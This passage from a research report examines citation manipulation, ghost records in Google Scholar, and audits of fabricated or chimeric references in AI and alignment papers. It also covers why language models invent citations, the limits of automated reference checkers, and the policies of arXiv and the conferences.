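Liebel also checked the arXiv papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the conference paper, and none of them did. Google Scholar pools different versions of a work, so it may have merged some fakes with the preprints they copied, but this is a guess. If an automated survey of alignment research didn't detect a reworded copy, it could also report one experiment as two independent studies with the same result.

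Erdoğan and colleagues studied a larger operation, starting with five ResearchGate accounts they suspected of selling citations. The accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers, and the team found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists among them. One author had received 22 of 27 ResearchGate citations (81%) from these groups, and another 224 of 436. The team could collect only about a quarter of the references, so some of these lists may differ in the references it didn't collect. The researchers also warn that appearing in a group doesn't prove involvement, since sellers may cite uninvolved authors to make a list look natural.

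The trade in citations may be growing. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association ALPSP, reports that paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) increasingly offer citations in packages of 10, 25 or 50. The extra references that Besançon and colleagues found in one publisher's Crossref metadata also inflate citation counts. *When scientific citations go rogue* (LLRX, 2024), by the team that discovered the practice, calls them "sneaked references" and treats them as manipulation.

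### Records of papers that do not exist

Some of the invented author's 20 papers cited other papers that nobody had written. Google Scholar created entries for those too, and counted the citations to them. These entries are citation-only records, which a database creates when papers cite a work it has never found. Google Scholar marks them as citations, and they have no abstract and usually no link.

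*Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes most of the steps by which such a record can mislead people. Suppose a language model invents the paper *Weak Oversight at Scale* and a researcher leaves it in a reference list. Google Scholar extracts the reference, finds no matching document and creates a record. A second researcher finds the record, assumes the paper is real and cites it. A third then asks an AI agent whether the paper exists. The agent probably can't search Google Scholar, which blocks most automated access, but it finds the second researcher's reference list on the open web and answers that the paper is real. The reference now seems to have support from a database, a published paper and an AI check, but all three derive from the same invented reference.

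Tay examined a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. The free version of ChatGPT said the paper existed, but its source was a journal's web page that merely cited the paper. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake by finding a social media post about it, but its answers changed with the wording of the question.

Some of the papers citing this ghost reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. That would suggest human error, such as a garbled title that others copied. Tay cautions that the citing papers come from very poor sources and may be misdated, which is plausible given the fake journal article dated 2015.

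*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) provides firmer evidence. Elsevier's instructions to authors included a made-up reference, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show the correct format, and Harzing and Kroonenberg found 398 papers in Web of Science that cited it. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and the main cause seems to have been authors who filled in a template and forgot to delete the example. So databases were counting citations to nonexistent work well before ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence that records mislead searchers, because most of these authors probably never searched for the paper. But Harzing and Kroonenberg could open 12 of the 20 most cited of these papers, and eight of the 12 used the reference to support a statement on an unrelated subject.

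Language models produce such references much faster. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references and estimated that the fabricated share in new arXiv papers had reached 0.39% by August 2025. They also found that the number of references Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them rose steeply from 2024. In their charts, the rate is below half a percent for bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, and around 1% for PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.

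These rates include real works that Google Scholar never found online, which is why they were above zero before ChatGPT. They also don't measure the share of fabricated references that acquire a record. Measuring that would require taking a sample of references known to be fabricated and looking them up some months later. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a record only after several papers cite the same work, but one citation may be enough, because Zhao and colleagues designed their checks to guard against records that come from a single citing paper.

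The same problem affects the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which counts a reference as real if Google Scholar has a citation-only record for it with at least three citations. The ghost reference with 43 citations would pass. They chose lenient rules so that their estimate would more likely be too low than too high, and lowering the threshold to two citations still produced a similar rise. But as fabricated works gain citations, more of them will cross any fixed threshold, and later audits that use the same rule will miss a growing share.

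Many AI literature tools rely instead on OpenAlex, which discards references it can't match, or on Semantic Scholar, which according to Tay seems to do the same. But if the matching is too loose, these databases may attach a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title, crediting that paper with a citation it never received. *GhostCite* (2026), another study of the problem, warns that fabricated references also distort measures such as the h-index. The distortion probably favours well-known researchers, since the real authors named in fabricated references tend to be highly cited.

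Excluding every citation-only record would be a mistake in alignment research. Tay's blog posts have such records because scholarly papers cite them, and a forum post on alignment could get one in the same way. For some posts, it may be the only record in a scholarly index. A tool could instead treat each citation-only record as a lead and accept that the work exists only after opening it.

### What a citation count can show

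Even if every citation were genuine, a citation count could mean several things. People use it to judge whether other researchers noticed a paper, whether the paper is good and, in alignment, whether the work makes AI less dangerous.

A citation count is most useful for the first of these. Even then, it misses readers who never publish anything a crawler can find, and it includes people who cite the paper without reading it. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of citers read the original. Most of the field's papers have also had little time to collect citations, since 1,743 of the 2,328 safety papers (75%) in the census of machine-learning conferences date from 2025 or 2026.

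Quality is harder to infer from citation counts, because researchers cite a paper when they build on it, but also when they use its dataset, disagree with it or need an example of a common view. Smarsly's review of earlier studies, which concentrates on civil engineering, reports that award-winning papers in that field often have below-average citation counts. The relationship between citations and quality may not be as weak in alignment, but there is no obvious reason to expect a strong one. "The art of writing a scientific article" has 398 citing papers even though it has no content.

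A citation count carries almost no information about risk. Suppose one paper presents a training method that companies adopt because it makes chatbots more useful, and another shows that the method fails when a model can deceive its overseers. The first could easily get 50 times as many citations, mostly from people improving products. Someone deciding whether the method is safe would need the second paper more.

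A tool that ranks alignment research by citations would therefore tend to favour older papers and papers that other machine learning researchers find useful. New results and conceptual work from the forums would rank low. If AI agents read only the top of the list and cite what they read, the papers already there would gain still more citations. Manipulation also has more effect in a small field. In a subject with a few dozen papers, most of them recent, 50 citations for $300 could well put a paper near the top. None of the investigations above looked for bought citations in alignment research, so there is no evidence yet that anyone has exploited this weakness.

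Dropping citation counts altogether would probably still make most literature pipelines worse. When Kirchner and colleagues' classifier picked out 4,621 arXiv papers, somebody had to decide which to read first. Citations are easy to collect, reflect what thousands of researchers thought worth mentioning, and don't depend on the language model doing the survey. If many independent groups cite a paper, a survey should probably discuss it, even if only to explain why it is wrong. Smarsly also accepts counts as one indicator among several, but objects to using them uncritically and on their own.

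Citation counts are much more useful for finding papers to read than for ruling papers out. A low count is a poor reason to skip a paper, especially if it is new or appeared on a forum. Comparing papers of the same age and subject removes some of the bias.

A second database can expose some of the manipulation. For the five most suspicious authors in Ibrahim and colleagues' data, an average of 96% of the citations from their peak year were missing from Scopus, compared with 43% for similar authors. A selective database also leaves out many apparently normal citations, and the missing share could be higher for alignment research, which relies heavily on preprints and forum posts.

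Ibrahim and colleagues also propose the c²-index to measure how concentrated an author's citations are. It is the largest number *n* for which *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. The five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45, while very few in a random sample of 900 scored above 10. A pioneer in a small field could also score highly, because later papers may cite many of that person's works together. The team therefore multiplies the index by the share of the author's citations that come from those *n* papers. On this adjusted measure, no Nobel laureate scored above 2, while four scientists involved in public citation or publishing scandals all scored above 5. A tool would need complete reference lists to calculate either number, but Google Scholar shows which papers cite a work, not which works a paper cites.

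## Nonexistent references across 2.5 million papers

A record of a nonexistent paper usually starts with a reference in a real one. Zhao and colleagues estimated how common such references are, using 111 million references from 2.5 million papers released from 2020 onwards on arXiv, bioRxiv, PubMed Central and SSRN (which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities).

### From unmatched references to an estimate

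The audit checks only whether the title in each reference belongs to a known work. Software extracts the title and searches for it in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in spelling and format. This matched 95.1% of the references and left 4.9% unmatched.

Many of the unmatched references cited news stories or other non-academic sources, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to discard entries unlikely to be academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Re-extracting the remaining titles and searching again cut it to 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references. The team then looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted any with a clear match, or with a citation-only record that several papers supported.

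Some of the unmatched references are to real works, and the unmatched share was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the earlier share as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess as fabricated.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.6% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.0% have none now. If *u*₀ is the old unmatched share and *u* the new one, then

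fabricated share of all references = *u* − *u*₀ = 0.4%

chance that an unmatched reference is fabricated = (*u* − *u*₀) / *u* = 40%.

Six in ten unmatched references are not fabricated. The subtraction avoids counting these as fabricated because errors that occur at a constant rate cancel out. It also let the team find what fabricated references have in common without identifying individual ones.

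### What the audit found

| Collection | Papers | References | Fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central supplies almost two-thirds of the August total because it is so large. (Its monthly number must be an estimate for the whole archive, since the sample alone has too few references to produce it.)

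Most of the affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than 10%, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A literature tool that discarded the obviously bad papers would still take in most of the fabricated references.

arXiv's moderators stop some of them. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in these were fabricated. Moderation therefore removes more than its share of fabricated references, even though nobody designed it to check them. But most submissions get through, and the team estimates that 78.8% of the fabricated references sent to arXiv appear on the site.

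Journals also miss most fabricated references. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, and 85.3% of those references were still there. The true figure for fabricated references could be somewhat lower, because some unmatched references are to real works, which authors had no reason to remove. A journal's standing is a poor guide to its rate of fabricated references. Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent pattern.

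The design can't identify which references are fabricated. It also assumes that the ordinary error rate has stayed the same since 2022. If authors now cite more real works that databases lack, the excess includes some of those. This could affect alignment papers, which cite many forum posts and laboratory web pages. The GPT-4o-mini step should discard many of these, but it might miss a post with a title like a paper's.

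The evidence that language models caused the rise is indirect but fairly strong. Fabricated references are more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds for individual papers. It is hard to think of another change after 2022 that would produce both patterns.

The audit also misses chimeric references with a real title and invented authors, as well as citations to sources that don't support the claim, which the team believes are the more common problem. Its estimates are therefore probably too low as a measure of bad references in general.

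### Why the conference audits disagree

Zhao and colleagues found higher rates of nonexistent references in computer science than in most other fields, but they don't give a separate rate for alignment research. The closest evidence comes from conferences where alignment researchers publish.

The best-known cases are from GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking references. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports a scan of 4,841 of the conference's 5,290 papers and lists 100 fabricated references from 53 of them. GPTZero benefits from making the problem look serious, and the article advertises its product, but it printed all 100 references, so anyone can check them. One team whose paper was flagged replied that its reference was a garbled entry for a real paper with the same first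 author.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by their main fault. Ansari judged 66 to be wholly invented and 27 to mix real and false details. Four had a working identifier that led to a different paper, two were unfinished templates, including one credited to "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that belonged to no real paper. Ansari did the sorting alone, and the lines between categories are unclear. For example, the 66 include the garbled entry for a real paper.

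Three other audits looked for nonexistent references in conference papers. *GhostCite* checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and security conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) checked accepted papers at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and a security conference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing.

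| Audit | Papers from 2025 | What counts | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | 4,841 at NeurIPS | Invented or altered authors, title or identifier, of a kind typical of AI | 1.1% |
| *GhostCite* | 14,607 at eight conferences | Untraceable work, or a badly wrong title | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 at three conferences | No such paper, or at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
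| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS | No such work, or a substantially wrong author list | About 5% with two or more |

The 0.39% for arXiv is a share of references, so it isn't comparable with any of these percentages. ArXiv papers in that audit average about 30 references each. If fabricated references were distributed at random, about 11% of papers would contain at least one. The actual share is lower because fabricated references cluster in the same papers.

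Much of the remaining difference comes from how the papers define a nonexistent reference. *GhostCite* compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with invented authors, which Russinovich and colleagues count as nonexistent. Sakai and colleagues also compare authors, venues and page numbers, but they checked only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, so they would usually miss an invented journal article.

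The audits also differ in how they confirmed suspicious references. People checked them in the other three, whereas Russinovich and colleagues relied on software backed by web searches and describe theirs as "likely". Such software can be badly wrong. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), for example, corrected an earlier estimate from 17% to 0.14%. GPTZero's figure is probably too low, since the company says it found hundreds of cases and published only the 100 it had confirmed.

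Ordinary citation mistakes also inflate some of the counts. *GhostCite* found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024, with little change from year to year. The most frequent invalid reference, which appeared in 16 papers, gave the wrong title for a well-known paper on robustness. The error probably came from a "cite" button on OpenReview, the website that hosts many conferences' reviews. Subtracting the earlier average from the 2025 rate of 1.61%, as Zhao and colleagues would, leaves an excess of 0.72 percentage points, less than half of that year's rate.

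The audits agree much better on the trend, which is upward. At the ACL conferences, the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. It reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025. The rise seems to have continued into 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed three fabricated references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. Tay describes another audit in which the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers grew from about four in 2023 to 57 in early 2026.

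Sakai and colleagues broke down EMNLP's 2025 papers by subject and found that "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" was among the areas with a higher proportion of affected papers. They suggest that new areas struggle to find qualified reviewers, and EMNLP had only introduced this area that year. But there were only 105 affected papers across all areas, so a few papers could change the ranking.

### Why models invent references

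A language model that writes a reference from memory predicts the text piece by piece instead of looking it up. Because references follow a rigid format, the model can easily produce a likely author, title and venue that don't belong together.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, including AI. The share that Naser's software could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are slightly too high, because eight of 75 references flagged as fabricated turned out to be real. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, the models gave none in 3,030 answers. The danger therefore arises when someone asks for references, which includes anyone who has a model write a literature survey.

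New papers are the hardest for a model to recall. In Naser's test, models fabricated 74.1% of references when prompted for recent work and 55.0% when prompted for foundational work. *GhostCite* tested 13 models and found that the fabricated share rose from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. This is a problem for AI safety, where three-quarters of the papers in the conference census date from 2025 or 2026. The models in both tests are now old, and their successors have been trained on more recent papers. But every model's training data has a cutoff date, and a model without a search tool will have the least information about the newest papers.

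Some authors pick up nonexistent references without using AI. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", a jailbreaking paper that does not exist, and at least two papers had cited it. They also found that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both listed a real safety paper, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, without its first author.

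Fabricated references could also feed back into the models, since developers train them on papers from sites such as arXiv. Ansari offers one possible case, in which a reference on GPTZero's list, from a NeurIPS paper, had already appeared in an earlier preprint. Ansari concludes that a model probably learned the reference from the preprint. But both papers describe a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint is almost certainly an earlier version of the NeurIPS paper, and the authors may have kept the reference. This case is therefore poor evidence of feedback, though feedback is still plausible.

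### Why famous authors get the credit

Many authors in fabricated references are also invented. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes imaginary researchers with names such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen who appear in the academic record. Zhao and colleagues found that authors in fabricated references were 22% less likely to match any existing profile than authors in real references.

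When the names did match real people, those people were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors cited in real references from the same month and field. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. Famous researchers probably appear more because their names occur often in the training data near the field's vocabulary, which makes them likely continuations. In an example from GPTZero's list, a NeurIPS paper credits Neel Nanda, who is well known in interpretability, with an article on "induction heads in GPT-2" that nobody can find.

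The same preference affects the real papers that models recommend. In Naser's test, the confirmed references from GPT-5-mini had a median of 1,036 citations, and the lowest median for any model was 359. When *GhostCite* repeated its requests, the works that came up repeatedly were famous, such as the paper that introduced U-Net, a standard design for image analysis. Zhao and colleagues found a similar but less certain pattern in published work. Papers with fabricated references cited more prominent authors in their valid references than comparable papers did.

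This preference for highly cited papers may do more harm to an alignment survey than fabricated references. Looking up the titles would not reveal it, because the papers are real. Few safety papers from the past two years can have close to 1,000 citations, so a model that relied on memory would leave most of them out.

### How rarely people check

*GhostCite* includes a survey of 94 researchers, which helps explain how fabricated references get past authors and reviewers. Of these researchers, 41.5% admitted to copying machine-readable reference entries into their papers without checking them. Among those who used AI tools for research, 17% had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

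Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and respondents may have overstated how careful they are, but the results fit the audits. NeurIPS instructed its reviewers to flag fabricated references in 2025 (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*), yet they still missed a reference that listed "Firstname Lastname" as an author.

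Authors also can't safely rely on a language model to check references. *GhostCite* tested its 13 models on 100 references, half of them valid. The models judged correctly 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Newer models with proper search tools would probably do much better.

### The rules at arXiv and the conferences

arXiv has the strictest known penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions show clear signs of unchecked AI output. The post, which FlowingData (2026) quotes, makes each author responsible for the whole paper "irrespective of how the contents were generated". The Next Web calls it the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform.

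arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that the threshold for a ban is "incontrovertible evidence". References to nonexistent papers can meet it. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. After the ban, some authors can submit only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

NeurIPS and ICLR treat fabricated references as possible grounds for rejecting a paper, according to Shmatko and colleagues, and NeurIPS may also revoke an acceptance. But the NeurIPS board sounded more lenient when it told Goldman that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, and that an author might only have asked a model to format a partial reference. ICLR has hired GPTZero to check submissions during peer review.

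Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties because an author may have copied the error from a database. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and encourage corrections afterwards. Their argument is convincing for a paper with one bad entry, but much weaker for the NeurIPS paper with 13, since nobody is likely to copy that many nonexistent works from Google Scholar by accident. A sensible rule would probably depend on the number and kind of errors, which arXiv's requirement of incontrovertible evidence allows.

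Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Gault (2026) reports that submissions have doubled in two years and moderators are struggling to keep up. Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026). Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) found that arXiv still received 42,000 new papers in October.

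Running software over all of arXiv's new papers would cost about $1,700 a month, at the four cents a paper that Russinovich and colleagues report for one conference. Most of the work would be confirming what the software flags. If arXiv's papers produced flags at the same rate as those in *GhostCite*, there would be about 1,900 references to check every month. *GhostCite* needed 16 research assistants and about a month to check 2,530.

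## An audit that reported 17% and was corrected to 0.14%

Confirming flags by hand is slow, but an audit that skips this step can be badly wrong. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) reported in January that software could not trace 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language models to any real document. İlter had chosen surveys because other papers copy references from them, so one error can spread. In November İlter withdrew the 17.0% figure and reported that 0.14% of the references were fabricated.

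### How the January version reached 17%

The January pipeline extracted the text of each survey from its PDF and cut it into citations. If a citation contained an identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or an arXiv number, the software looked it up. Otherwise it searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the title and scored the closest match:

similarity = 100 × (1 − *d* / *L*).

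Here *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. Two 100-character titles that differ by ten such edits score 90. The pipeline accepted scores of 85 or more and labelled scores from 50 to 85 "sloppy" and lower scores "phantom".

The January paper found 939 phantoms among 5,514 citations, or 17%. It attributed 78.5% of them to text that PDF extraction had damaged, and classed only 48, or 0.9% of all citations, as pure hallucinations. This breakdown already gave readers reason to doubt the 17% figure. But the paper called 17% an "equilibrium of decay" and argued that the true rate was probably higher. The rate would be 26.7%, for example, if 30% of the citations that the pipeline couldn't classify were phantoms too.

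The paper also projected that if each generation of surveys took its references from the last and lost 17% of them, only half would still be verifiable after 3.7 generations. At a rate of 0.14%, the same formula gives about 480 generations.

### Four errors

One error was in the pattern that extracted DOIs, which kept matching letters, dots, colons and slashes after the DOI had ended. PDF extraction often deletes spaces, so the pattern could include the text that followed. In one case the software looked up a DOI, the word "URL" and a web address as a single identifier, found no match and flagged the identifier as hallucinated. Of the 154 citations flagged this way, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI, 33 had a DOI that was cut short, and five had what looked like a complete DOI.

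The extraction step also recovered no citations from 16 of the 50 surveys, so the published rate covered only the other 34. The 16 omitted surveys contain 3,079 references, about a third of the total, and nine of the 13 fabrications that İlter later found.

The statistics for individual surveys were also unreliable, and İlter could not reproduce them from the archived data. The highest reported rate, 58.8%, came from figures stored before the pipeline reclassified some citations, while the overall 17.0% came from counts made afterwards. The 16 unread surveys were recorded as zeros in the archived figures.

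Finally, the January version gave the wrong study period. It described surveys from September 2024 to January 2026 and took a flat trend over 16 months as a sign that the rate had stabilised. The submission dates run from 8 September 2025 to 20 January 2026, and four and a half months is too short to establish much of a trend.

To find out what the 939 phantoms really were, İlter traced each one back to the surveys' source files.

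| January label | Citations | Real work, confirmed automatically | No such reference in the survey | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged text | 737 | 518 | 166 | 53 |
| Broken identifier | 154 | 121 | 20 | 13 |
| Pure hallucination | 48 | 13 | 22 | 13 |
| Total | 939 | 652 | 208 | 79 |

The 208 citations with no counterpart were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines. The last column includes real works with faulty details and sources the databases don't cover. İlter judged none of the 939 to be a fabrication, so the January pipeline had zero precision and zero recall as a detector of fabricated references.

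A control group of surveys from before ChatGPT would probably have exposed the problem. PDF damage is unrelated to language models, so the same pipeline would have flagged many phantom references in those surveys too. Zhao and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they subtracted the earlier share of unmatched references.

### The second audit

A question from a reader, Rafał Wrona, prompted the new audit. The software read each bibliography from the LaTeX files that authors upload to arXiv, which avoids errors from extracting text from PDFs. It checked whether a DOI was registered and compared the registered title with the one in the reference. It then looked up the arXiv number and compared the reference with both the first and latest titles, because authors sometimes rename their papers. After that, it searched Crossref and OpenAlex. If a lookup failed, for example because a service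 rejected the query, the software recorded "not checked" instead of "not found".

A second pass compared authors. İlter then judged 326 doubtful references by hand, with help from an AI assistant.

The corrected count was 13 fabricated or probably fabricated references among the 9,012 that the audit could check. One survey had seven and another had four, about 2% of the references in each. Two more surveys had one each, and the other 46 had none.

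A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.08% to 0.25%, but it treats the references as independent, and they clearly aren't. Without the two worst surveys, the rate would be about 0.02%, and adding another survey like the worst one would raise it from 0.14% to about 0.2%.

The judgements could also contain mistakes, because nobody checked them independently and 280 of the 326 relied on the record the software had found and general knowledge of the literature, without a separate search. The rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because İlter counted only references that were demonstrably or probably fabricated. It is lower than the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for new arXiv papers, though the two audits used different definitions.

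Faulty identifiers were more common than fabrications. The audit found 41 real works with identifier problems, and in 30 of these the identifier led to a different work. So an identifier that points to the wrong paper is by itself weak evidence of fabrication.

### Chimeric references

At least nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist as described. İlter's examples cite a real contribution, such as work by Schramowski and colleagues on a "moral direction" in language models, with authors, a title, a venue and an identifier that each suit the subject but don't belong together. A paper by an automated alignment researcher also contains a chimeric reference.

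*Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing education, includes a simple case. Of the 30 fabricated references it confirmed, 17 attached false details to a real title, and all 17 had at least some invented or wrong authors. This is one of them, field by field:

| Field | In the reference | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", with its subtitle | A real paper |
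| Venue and year | A computing education conference, 2023 | Correct |
| DOI | A registered identifier | Belongs to that paper |
| Authors | David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox | Prominent researchers in the field who did not write it |

A title search finds an exact match and the DOI leads to the right paper, so both checks pass. The problem shows up only when the author lists are compared.

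Other combinations pass simpler checks. Ansari describes a NeurIPS reference to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", credited to five authors including the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. No such paper exists, but the reference's arXiv number is real and belongs to a different paper. The number begins with 2107, arXiv's code for July 2021, which matches the year in the reference. A tool that tests only whether the link works would accept this reference, but one that compares titles would find the mismatch.

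Some of the chimeric references in the surveys were harder to catch because their titles were close to real ones. A title-match score between 50 and 85 looks like a careless citation of a real paper. Two of these references also gave the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. Another five had titles so different from the original that the search never found it, leaving the software no author list to compare.

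Comparing authors also produces false alarms. It flagged 67 references in the second audit, of which four were fabricated and only two were chimeric. One survey credited a *Nature* article to "Jo, A.", which looks like an invented author. The name matches the credit of the article's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so İlter suspects that software harvested the wrong name. In the computing education audit, 229 of 828 apparent author errors existed only in the publisher's database, which had, for example, turned "Chesñevar" into "Ches nevar".

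The line between a bad citation and a chimeric reference isn't always clear. One survey gave an altered title and the wrong first name for the lead author when it cited the paper on direct preference optimisation, a popular method for training models on human preferences. İlter counted this and three similar cases as real works with altered details. Counting all four as fabrications would raise the rate from 0.14% to 0.19%.

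The definition of a hallucination also affects how tools compare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested reference checkers on 14 types of faulty reference. Which checker ranked first depended on whether a real work cited with wrong details counted as a hallucination.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Before the author comparison and manual review, the second audit's software flagged 49 references because it could not find the work or because the identifier belonged to something else. Five of these were among the 13 fabrications.

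| | Fabricated | Not fabricated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 44 | 49 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 8,955 | 8,963 |
| Total | 13 | 8,999 | 9,012 |

Precision was 10% (5 of 49) and recall was 38% (5 of 13). The true recall may be lower, since the 13 don't include any fabrications that the whole audit missed.

The software wrongly flagged 44 of 8,999 genuine references, a false-positive rate of only 0.5%. Its precision was low because fabrications were so rare. A fabricated reference was about 79 times as likely as a genuine one to be flagged, but there were 692 genuine references for every fabricated one, so false flags outnumbered true ones by about nine to one. Even if the software had caught every fabrication, only 23% of its flags would have been correct. To reach 50%, it would also have needed a false-positive rate of about one in 700.

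Most checkers are nowhere near that. Kim and colleagues tested theirs on a collection in which 54% of references were fabricated, which makes precision look high. Applying the measured error rates to collections with fewer fabrications gives a very different picture:

| Checker | Fabrications caught | Valid references flagged | Precision if 54% are fabricated | If 2% are | If 0.14% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
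| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 92% | 16% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 87% | 10% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 47.8% | 71% | 4% | 0.3% |

Kim and colleagues treat a 2% rate as realistic for a conference, which is higher than the rates in the large audits. Newer models may well make fewer errors, but access to databases doesn't solve the problem by itself. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. The team's own checker combined with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, catching 99% of fabrications and wrongly flagging 3.7% of valid references. At İlter's rate, still only about 4% of the references it flagged would be fabricated. The team calls these results an upper bound because it developed its checker alongside the test.

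Tools also make many errors on real documents. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents; 33 of the references had problems. RefChecker, whose developer was lead author on one of the conference audits, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 valid references. The other four wrongly flagged between 20 and 53. Causes of the errors included faulty extraction from PDFs and gaps in the databases. Three documents are too few to rank the tools reliably, but a person clearly has to confirm what any of the five flags.

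A test that contains only fabrications cannot reveal this weakness. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that caught 94 of the 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS, mostly because the listed authors didn't match. A program that flagged every reference would have caught all 100. The paper acknowledges that its test cannot measure precision.

Most flags were also false alarms when Sakai and colleagues audited the ACL conferences. They flagged 2,950 papers and confirmed fabrications in 295 (10%).

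The number of flags in a paper helps narrow the search, because extraction errors and database gaps seldom cause several false flags in one paper, while fabricated references often occur together. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in 5% of the papers with one flag, 41% of those with three and all ten of those with nine or more. But checking only papers with at least three flags would have missed 199 of the 295 affected papers.

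Conferences that reject papers for fabricated references have had to check flags by hand. ICLR (2026) reported that its automated system had a "significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. ACL also had experts confirm every flagged reference before it rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026.

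### Grey literature

Grey literature, meaning web pages, reports and other work outside journals and conferences, caused many false alarms in the second audit. The software had a separate category for it but missed 79 such items, which İlter had to sort out by hand.

This problem would probably be worse in alignment research. If 1,000 papers like the imaginary one on weak supervisors each had 30 references, including eight to forum posts and laboratory web pages, a rate of 0.14% would mean about 42 fabricated references out of 30,000. A checker that mistook 5% of the 8,000 references to posts and web pages for missing papers would raise 400 false alarms.

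Treating all grey literature as genuine would remove those false alarms but let through any fabricated forum post. For example, one fabricated NeurIPS reference credits Neel Nanda with an article on induction heads, and Ansari notes that Nanda did write similar articles that year. A genuine article posted only on a blog could also be missing from the scholarly databases, so a checker would have to search the blog to tell it from a fabricated one.

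## Deep research agents: real sources and unsupported claims

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. Their reports often include unsupported citations, which point to real sources that don't contain the claim.

### From web pages to a report

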